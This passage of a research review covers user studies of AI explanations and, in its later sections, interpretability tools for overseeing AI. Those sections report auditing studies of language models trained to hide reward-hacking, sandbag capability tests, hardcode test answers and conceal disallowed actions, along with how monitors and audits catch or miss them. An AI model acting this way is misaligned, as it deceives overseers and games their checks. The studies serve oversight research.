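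Another reason is that people can feel they understand something when they don't. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in which people thought they knew how bicycles and zips worked until they had to explain them in detail. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues similarly found that people who read explanations of an AI model felt they understood it but predicted its decisions poorly. Fluent, confident wording may strengthen this feeling, because it makes an explanation easy to follow even when it contains nothing useful.

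Psychologists don't yet know exactly what causes such illusions. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) lists two other possible causes: people who know little about a subject may overestimate their knowledge, and people may process explanatory videos superficially.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether people would be satisfied with explanations that gave almost no information. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to claim US Social Security, the state pension. During practice, one group saw useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group saw uninformative ones, such as that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. A third saw only the right answers.

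In a later test without explanations, the average error was 2.5 years for the group that had seen useful explanations, 3.1 years for the group with empty ones and 2.9 years for the group with none. The group with useful explanations did clearly better than the group with empty ones, but the two were about equally satisfied with the AI. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier experiment with chess puzzles, also found better scores after useful explanations but no significant difference in ratings.

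Explanations can also improve people's opinion of a system that is failing. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), people rated systems that answered questions about pictures. When the answers were wrong, the median rating of the systems' overall competence was 1 without explanations and 2 with them.

### When people give the rating

Ratings may change once people find out how well they did. In HIVE, people's ratings of their own understanding fell after they learned their scores. In the pension experiment, participants saw their error on every test question before rating how much the explanations had helped them. Those with smaller errors tended to give higher ratings (r = −0.32 between error and rating).

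Late ratings may still be a poor measure of the explanations, because someone who is good at the task may credit an uninformative explanation for their own success. Hase and Bansal instead collected ratings of individual explanations, and these did not predict who would answer correctly.

People can also underestimate how much an explanation has taught them. *Better Together?* (2024) cites research in which detailed explanations of how a model works raised people's scores on tests of understanding but lowered their ratings of their own understanding. Participants in the paper's own study said the explanations had taught them something, yet most rated their understanding the same as before. They had also learned how much more there was to know, so they judged themselves by a stricter standard.

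### When preference and benefit coincide

People sometimes prefer the explanations that help them. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), 30 people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. An assistant suggested turns and was wrong about 30% of the time. It explained its suggestions with a sentence, a highlighted picture or a decision tree. People liked the sentences best and accepted fewer wrong suggestions with them than with highlighted pictures.

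But participants had learned beforehand which features showed that a suggestion was wrong. If the explanation mentioned the weather, for example, the suggestion was wrong. Such clues are easy to spot in a sentence, but explanations from real models rarely contain them. Even in this study, people's preferences did not fully predict which explanations helped them. People liked decision trees least, but were least likely to make several mistakes in a row with them. Individuals also did not generally do best with the form they preferred.

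In the food experiment, people who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only its answers, and were more accurate (74% against 68%). But the test of the accuracy difference treated about 2,000 answers from just 84 people as independent, so the benefit is less certain than the p-value of 0.02 implies.

People can also learn from an explanation they dislike. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, showed 24 people mock-ups of saliency, concept and prototype explanations for birds. People preferred labels that appeared when they pointed at part of the explanation. Half felt overwhelmed by a version that let them change the bird's features and see how the explanation changed. But six of the 16 people confused by the ordinary concept explanations worked out what those explanations meant by making such changes. One changed the colour of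 a body part to find out why some concepts were crossed out.

### What preferences are good for

Preference matters because an explanation can't help people who refuse to use it. The pathologists who tried SMILY said they were much more likely to use it in practice than a plain image search. People in HIVE were willing to give up some accuracy to get explanations. But people may do less than their stated preferences suggest. All the Merlin users were curious about the app's AI, but about half said they wouldn't go to much trouble to learn more.

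An explanation may also help people in ways that a test of whether they catch the AI's mistakes doesn't measure. Sreedharan and colleagues want people to be able to contest an AI's decision, which is easier if the AI gives a specific reason they can dispute. Most Merlin users wanted to learn about birds, and two experiments cited in *Help Me Help the AI* found that explanations helped beginners tell species apart. But researchers can also test whether people can contest a decision or have learned to identify a bird, and liking an explanation doesn't prove either.

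Ratings and interviews are well suited to finding out whether people enjoy an explanation, find it tiring or would choose to use it. They can also reveal problems that are easy to fix. Merlin users said that they didn't know whether a concept score of 1.7 was good, and that a prototype of a bird's feet wasn't very informative because few species can be distinguished by their feet. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings alongside measures of performance.

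Silva and colleagues show one way to combine the two. In a second study with 60 people, an assistant chose the form of each explanation at random, with probabilities given by

d_B = λ·d_P + (1 − λ)·d_T.

Here d_P favours the forms of explanation the person likes, and d_T favours those with which they have made fewer mistakes. The weight λ is high when the assistant expects the person to choose the correct turn. The assistant therefore tends to give an explanation the person prefers when a mistake is unlikely, and a more effective one when a mistake is likely.

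People accepted fewer wrong suggestions from this assistant than from one based only on their preferences. They gave the preference-only assistant more positive feedback during the drive, but seemed to judge it less favorably afterwards. Each comparison involved only some of the 60 participants, so these results are tentative. The combined method also needed the correct turn in advance, which a real assistant often wouldn't have. A simpler approach is to test several forms of explanation on past cases with known answers, and let people choose among those that work equally well.

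## How far do the results carry over to real users and real work?

The experiments show how people handle concept and prototype explanations in their first few minutes with them, mostly on material from outside their own field. They show much less about people who use such explanations regularly at work, and no published field study seems to have followed them. Explanations may work better or worse in practice than in the laboratory, because some features of the experiments made the participants' task harder than real use would be, and others made it easier.

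### Who took part, and in what

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (HIVE) | 950 crowd workers | Birds, everyday objects | Real |
| Colin and colleagues | 723 crowd workers | Huskies and wolves, leaves, foxes | Real |
| Bogani and colleagues | 705 lay people | Emails, sparrows | Real |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 248 people | Meals | Simulated |
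| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 125 crowd workers | Indoor and outdoor scenes | Real |
| Furby and colleagues | 104 lay people | Blackjack hands | Real |
| Müller and Klausing | 59 people without railway expertise | Railway scenes | Simulated |
| Chanda and colleagues (2024) | 116 clinicians | Skin images | Real |
| Furby and colleagues | 12 clinicians | Skin images | Real |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians | Fetal ultrasound | Real |

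Only the clinicians judged material from their own field. Birds are a popular subject for these studies partly because of one dataset of labelled photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds. *Help Me Help the AI* notes that researchers have developed and tested a large proportion of explanation methods for images on it. Panigrahi and colleagues used birds again in 2025.

The sessions were short, with HIVE's averaging 7 to 14 minutes depending on the explanation method. HIVE's crowd workers earned a rate based on $12 an hour, so they apparently lost no pay for accepting a wrong prediction. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers paid more. Low stakes may therefore have made HIVE's participants more careless than people would be at work.

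Reviews of the wider field describe similar samples. The 22 reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants, but seven simulated the AI, and 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Rong and colleagues cite a review of 73 sources on expertise, most of which included only five or perhaps ten experts. They list only about eight papers on concept explanations among the user studies they surveyed.

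Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers with a human study did not report how many people took part. Some evaluations only asked participants whether they found the method explainable. Suh and colleagues' figure of 0.7% probably understates how often researchers test explanations with people, because they searched only titles and abstracts for mentions of human testing. They cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five included an evaluation with users.

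The studies also measure different things. No measure appears in all 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report overreliance, and only eight report underreliance.

Measures of reliance can classify the same behaviour differently. For example, someone might first call a clay-colored sparrow a Brewer's sparrow, see the AI make the same mistake, and keep their answer. The basic definition of overreliance includes this case, but relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance exclude it because the person and the AI never disagreed. Two of the 22 studies use a third approach, which counts it as harmful reliance.

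Twenty of the 22 studies also had people answer before they saw the AI's advice. Someone who uploads a photo to an app usually sees the app's answer first and may never form their own opinion.

### What a small experiment can rule out

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concept explanations offer "little to no advantage" over example photographs for predicting a model's output. Participants who saw eight concepts were 64.8% accurate and those who saw examples were 60.0% accurate, with standard deviations of 23.9 and 30.2 points. Each group had 25 people. The standard error of the difference is

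√(23.9²/25 + 30.2²/25) ≈ 7.7 points,

and the 95% confidence interval is 4.8 ± 2.01 × 7.7, or about −11 to +20 points. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial advantage for either kind of explanation. The experiment found no clear advantage for concepts, but it did not show that there is none.

If the true difference were 4.8 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, each group would need about

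7.85 × (23.9² + 30.2²) / 4.8² ≈ 505 people.

The factor 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. Ramaswamy and colleagues spent about $800 on 125 participants. At that rate, two groups of this size would cost roughly $6,500.

Small experiments can also overestimate an advantage. With 25 people per group, a difference has to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant. If the true advantage is five points, any study of this size that finds a significant advantage will overestimate it at least threefold.

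### Missing knowledge, short sessions and simpler displays

HIVE hid the species names, but a birder who sees the name can reject a species that doesn't live in the area, even if the prototypes look convincing. We therefore can't infer from HIVE's acceptance rates how many wrong predictions a birder would accept.

The supplementary material for *HIVE* describes a version of the agreement task that showed people three photographs of the predicted species alongside a saliency map. On birds, adding the photographs raised participants' sensitivity (d′) from about 0.15 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM and from 0.5 to 0.8 with BagNet. Sensitivity was 0.53 with ProtoPNet, whose explanations always include pictures of the predicted species. ProtoPNet's lead over plain Grad-CAM may therefore be due to those pictures rather than to the matching of parts.

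Short sessions are most limiting for conclusions about what people can learn. With months of practice, a user might learn that a certain kind of poor match usually means an error. They might also stop reading the explanations, as one clinician in the fetal-age study did after losing interest in the model. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom studied how reliance changes over repeated use, so it is unclear which outcome is more common.

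Simplified displays can make a method look better than it is. Kim and colleagues tried to present each method "in as favorable of a way as possible". Participants did poorly with ProtoTree even when they saw only part of its decision path. A real user would have to check the whole path, so this negative result probably carries over to real use.

The effect of simplification is less clear for ProtoPNet. Kim and colleagues removed 331 of its 2,000 prototypes to make the model easier to interpret, and showed the remaining ones in random order without their scores. The shorter display was easier to read, but the scores might have helped an experienced user spot a weak match.

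### Errors are rarer in use

Half of the predictions in HIVE's agreement task were wrong, compared with 20.1% of ProtoPNet's predictions on the test photographs. Errors were therefore about two and a half times as common in the experiment. The table applies participants' acceptance rates (73.2% of correct predictions and 53.6% of wrong ones) to both error rates.

| | Half of predictions wrong | 20.1% of predictions wrong |
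|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted predictions that are wrong | 42% | 16% |
| Share of rejected predictions that are wrong | 63% | 30% |
| Share of predictions judged correctly | 60% | 68% |
| The same share for someone who accepts everything | 50% | 80% |

In the experiment, people scored 10 points higher than someone who accepted every prediction. At the model's usual error rate, they would score 12 points lower, because most of the predictions they rejected would be correct. As in Nguyen and colleagues' bird experiment, the lower score might still be acceptable if missed errors had very serious consequences.

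This calculation assumes that people would accept predictions at the same rates when errors are rare, which may not be true. In visual searches, people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyse an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, although they knew the proportion. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but raised more false alarms. A majority vote of seven students did not help when 10% of the cells were cancerous, because the typical student was more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to find it.

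The students were looking for rare cells, not rare AI errors, and saw no explanations. If the effect carries over, people would miss a larger share of a model's errors in daily use than in a balanced experiment, but would also reject fewer correct predictions.

Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in images with known answers and gave people feedback on those. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. A similar approach might help people who check an AI's predictions, but this experiment did not test that.

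### A bird app in daily use

The closest field evidence comes from interviews with 20 active users of Merlin, a bird identification app. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports what they said about trusting the app. *Help Me Help the AI* uses the same interviews. Eleven of the users opened the app several times a week.

Most users described the app as very successful and said it seemed to be right nine or ten times out of ten. That was probably about right, since one of its developers had put its accuracy at around 90% for good photographs in 2016. But users didn't accept every identification, and were more sceptical if the species was rare in the area or was one of the many small brown birds that even experts confuse. Some compared their photograph with the app's reference pictures, checking the shape of the bill, for example. Others looked for a bird they had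 only heard, or asked more experienced birders. Four rejected identifications they couldn't verify.

Three users who knew little about birds said they could not judge whether the app was right, even though two of them had a strong background in AI. This fits the formal argument by Chen, Feng and colleagues that people need knowledge of the task to recognise a model's errors.

The researchers also asked about two imaginary situations with more at stake. In one, a vet needed to know a sick bird's species to choose a treatment. Some users would have tried the app but checked its answer carefully. Others doubted that it could identify the bird, and one pointed out that its training data probably included few sick birds. In the other, a game show played for money, several would have used the app only if they were short of time or had to identify a bird by its song.

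These birders seem far more careful than the crowd workers in HIVE, but the two studies are hard to compare. The birders knew the species name, the place and the season, and they cared about the answer. They also described their own behaviour, and nobody counted how many wrong identifications they had accepted. People who had stopped using the app might have answered differently.

The study also did not test concept or prototype explanations. When users compared a bill with a reference picture, they did themselves roughly what a prototype explanation does automatically. But the explanations they saw in the interviews were mock-ups that nobody had used outdoors.

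The interviews also give reason for caution about trust ratings from laboratory studies. Kim and colleagues define trust as an attitude towards something that could let you down in a way that has consequences. They argue that when participants have nothing to lose, a rating measures confidence instead. A high rating for a model with explanations in a ten-minute task may therefore be a poor guide to whether the same person would depend on it at work.

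### Why researchers simplify

Simplified experiments allow checks and comparisons that are difficult in the field. Merlin's users often could not find out whether an identification was right, but HIVE used photographs whose true species were known. HIVE also gave prototypes and saliency maps the same task, so that these quite different methods could be compared. In daily use, people choose when to open an app and which answers to check, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation or the user's own caution prevented a mistake.

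Cost is another reason. One of HIVE's Grad-CAM studies cost $70 for 50 participants. Kim and colleagues say that the larger obstacles are usually the time and expertise needed to design the study and its interface. They published their code to reduce that work, and Ramaswamy and colleagues built their own experiment on it. Low costs also make it easier to repeat a study or recruit more crowd workers, but specialists remain expensive and hard to find.

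Perhaps the best argument for simple experiments is that they can prove a claim wrong. Researchers often use a few well-chosen examples to argue that a method is interpretable, but such examples can't refute that claim. HIVE tested whether lay people can reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones with these explanations, and found that they don't. This is evidence against any claim that the explanations make errors obvious to everyone, but much weaker evidence against a claim about ornithologists, who know which differences between two sparrows matter.

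Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is far from real use. Ideally, they would run the evaluation with experts or users of a real application, such as bird experts choosing between several explanation methods for a model that identifies species.

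## What do the studies imply for people who oversee AI with interpretability tools?

The user studies give reason not to rely on one person's impression of one explanation. They are weaker evidence about trained auditors, who may have days to work and several tools to check against each other. The evidence from the few exercises that resemble real oversight is more hopeful but very incomplete.

### Four links in a chain

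Interpretability tools are methods for examining what happens inside a model, and concept explanations are one kind. For such a tool to help an overseer, four things have to happen in turn. The tool must report something true about the model (T), and the overseer must understand it (U), notice what is wrong (N) and act correctly (A). The chance that all four happen is

P(T) × P(U | T) × P(N | T, U) × P(A | T, U, N),

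where each factor is the chance of one step given that the earlier ones succeeded. If every factor were 80%, the whole chain would hold only 41% of the time.

User studies have tested each link, but mostly one at a time.

| Link | Examples of studies | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's report is true | Adebayo and colleagues | Flaws that nobody planted |
| The overseer understands it | Colin and colleagues; Fel and colleagues | Models with thousands of concepts |
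| The overseer notices what is wrong | Kim and colleagues (HIVE); Müller and Klausing | Professional overseers and rare faults |
| The overseer acts correctly | Furby and colleagues; Bogani and colleagues | Decisions such as whether to release a model |

Enouen and Galhotra came closest to testing the whole chain, because they measured whether a model improved after users had marked its irrelevant concepts. But their study had six users and used small image classifiers.

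The third link looks especially weak. In the railway experiment, most people did not rate an AI lower for relying on the background. Müller and Klausing also found that two relevant features, the person's direction and distance from the tracks, affected ratings more when participants agreed with the AI's decision. People may therefore pay less attention to how an AI reached an answer once they have rejected it.

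### Four teams and a hidden objective

Auditing exercises test several links at once. Researchers give a language model a hidden behaviour, and teams who don't know what it is try to find it. In an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), the model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and further training had taught it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden behaviour.

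The three successful teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into "features". Researchers describe each feature in words, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The exercise shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but not how much the sparse autoencoders helped, because the teams that had them also had the training data. Only one team had limited access, so its failure is weak evidence that access mattered. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was that team.

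A later exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025) concerned models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), outputs alone were not enough to identify these models.

### When AI agents do the auditing

Exercises with human auditors are hard to repeat because skilled ones are scarce and can't search the same model again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It ran 16 investigations per model with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which succeeded if any of them was right.

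| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the model has to continue | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changes to the activations intended to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best conditions used techniques that don't examine the agent's internals, and in each one a helper model wrote many varied inputs for the agent. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

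Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The five tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

Agents can miss a behaviour even when a tool gives them relevant evidence. One model wrote the expected test answers directly into its code instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found clearly relevant features, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. With the honesty tool, the evidence itself was often wrong, because the tool made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

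A sparse autoencoder also made a large difference in one case, where a model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 when it also had the autoencoder's features, which led it to ask about AI policy. However, with three other tools it succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts.

The scores don't measure false alarms, because every model had a hidden behaviour and an agent wasn't penalised for making nine wrong guesses alongside a right one. A real overseer also has to recognise when a model has no hidden behaviour.

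The results may also not carry over to other faults, because narrow training of this kind can leave unusually clear traces inside a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find implanted behaviours also helps find naturally occurring ones.

The benchmark also cannot replace studies with people, because its investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use the tools better, and people might do better or worse than either kind of agent. People read sparse autoencoder features in the evaluations of SAEfarer and ConceptViz, but those evaluations don't show how often the participants interpreted a feature correctly.

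### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The strongest positive case comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for concepts that human players lack.

They compared the line of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations after t moves of a better and a worse line, a concept is a direction v for which

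v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The method looks for a vector v with few non-zero entries, so that the concept contains little irrelevant information. The researchers then kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. They also required each concept to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description for any concept.

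| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but these counts imply that it is at least 0.3. With a standard error of 0.3, the gain would still be statistically significant, but much less precise than reported.

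A larger problem is that the study had no control group. The players may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general, without learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is less likely for players who routinely search for such moves.

They did run the necessary comparison with AI students. A student network trained on a concept's examples improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In a similar test with people, some grandmasters would study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions.

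A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the task was a kind of forward simulation. The results suggest that exceptional experts can understand something true about a network even when nobody has put it into words. But the players were learning from AlphaZero, a stronger player, and the study did not test whether they could notice when it was wrong.

### From activations to sentences

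Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) motivates this approach by saying that earlier tools, such as sparse autoencoders, taught researchers a great deal but produced output that people still had to interpret.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Text that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to rebuild.

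Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true as a person would understand it. Training doesn't directly reward clear or faithful descriptions, and the two copies could in principle end up using words differently from how people do. In tests on three Claude models, though, the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so in its output. The researchers checked such findings with independent methods. On an automated auditing benchmark, agents with the tool beat the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. This shows the tool's contribution more clearly than the exercise with four teams did, though the investigators were again AI agents.

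Sentences should make the second link easier, but they could make the third harder. In the dog-breed experiment by Naiseh and colleagues, fluent narratives made people more likely to accept wrong predictions. Nobody has shown that descriptions of activations have the same effect, but text may not be easier to check just because it is easier to read.

According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic was running production monitors based on such tools in December 2026, but its interpretability team did not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

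Overseers may soon learn less from a model's outputs and written reasoning, which is one reason for the change. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to investigate past incidents, including attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions. These investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

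Monitoring also changes the human reader's task, because most of the flagged cases may be harmless. In an invented example, a monitor checks 100,000 conversations, ten of which contain serious misbehaviour, and flags 90% of those ten and 1% of the rest. It flags nine real cases and about 1,000 harmless ones, so less than 1% of the flags a person reviews are real cases. Epping and colleagues found that people tend to overlook rare targets, so reviewing the flags could be unusually difficult even when the monitor works fairly well.

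### How different are auditors from crowd workers?

HIVE's participants had to judge a fixed display, but an auditor who sees a suspicious feature can write new prompts, search the training data or try a second tool. So the auditor's first impression only needs to suggest what to test. The agent that found the model's bias against AI regulation worked this way.

Auditors may also know much more about the model, and they have a reason to be suspicious. But they are suspicious partly because a team that joins an auditing game can expect to find something. Someone who reviews a model every week and usually finds nothing may look less carefully.

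Expertise alone offers little protection. Dermatologists gained little from named features. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. They argue that skilled professionals are especially at risk when they lack the time or resources to check. The results from the three successful auditing teams therefore apply better to a thorough investigation before release than to a quick daily review.

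### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

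Under the Act, these rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Knowing about overreliance may not prevent it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as usually unintentional, so an overseer could know about automation bias and still accept a wrong answer. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, warning people about possible shortcuts did not make them reject the flawed model unless they also saw concept scores.
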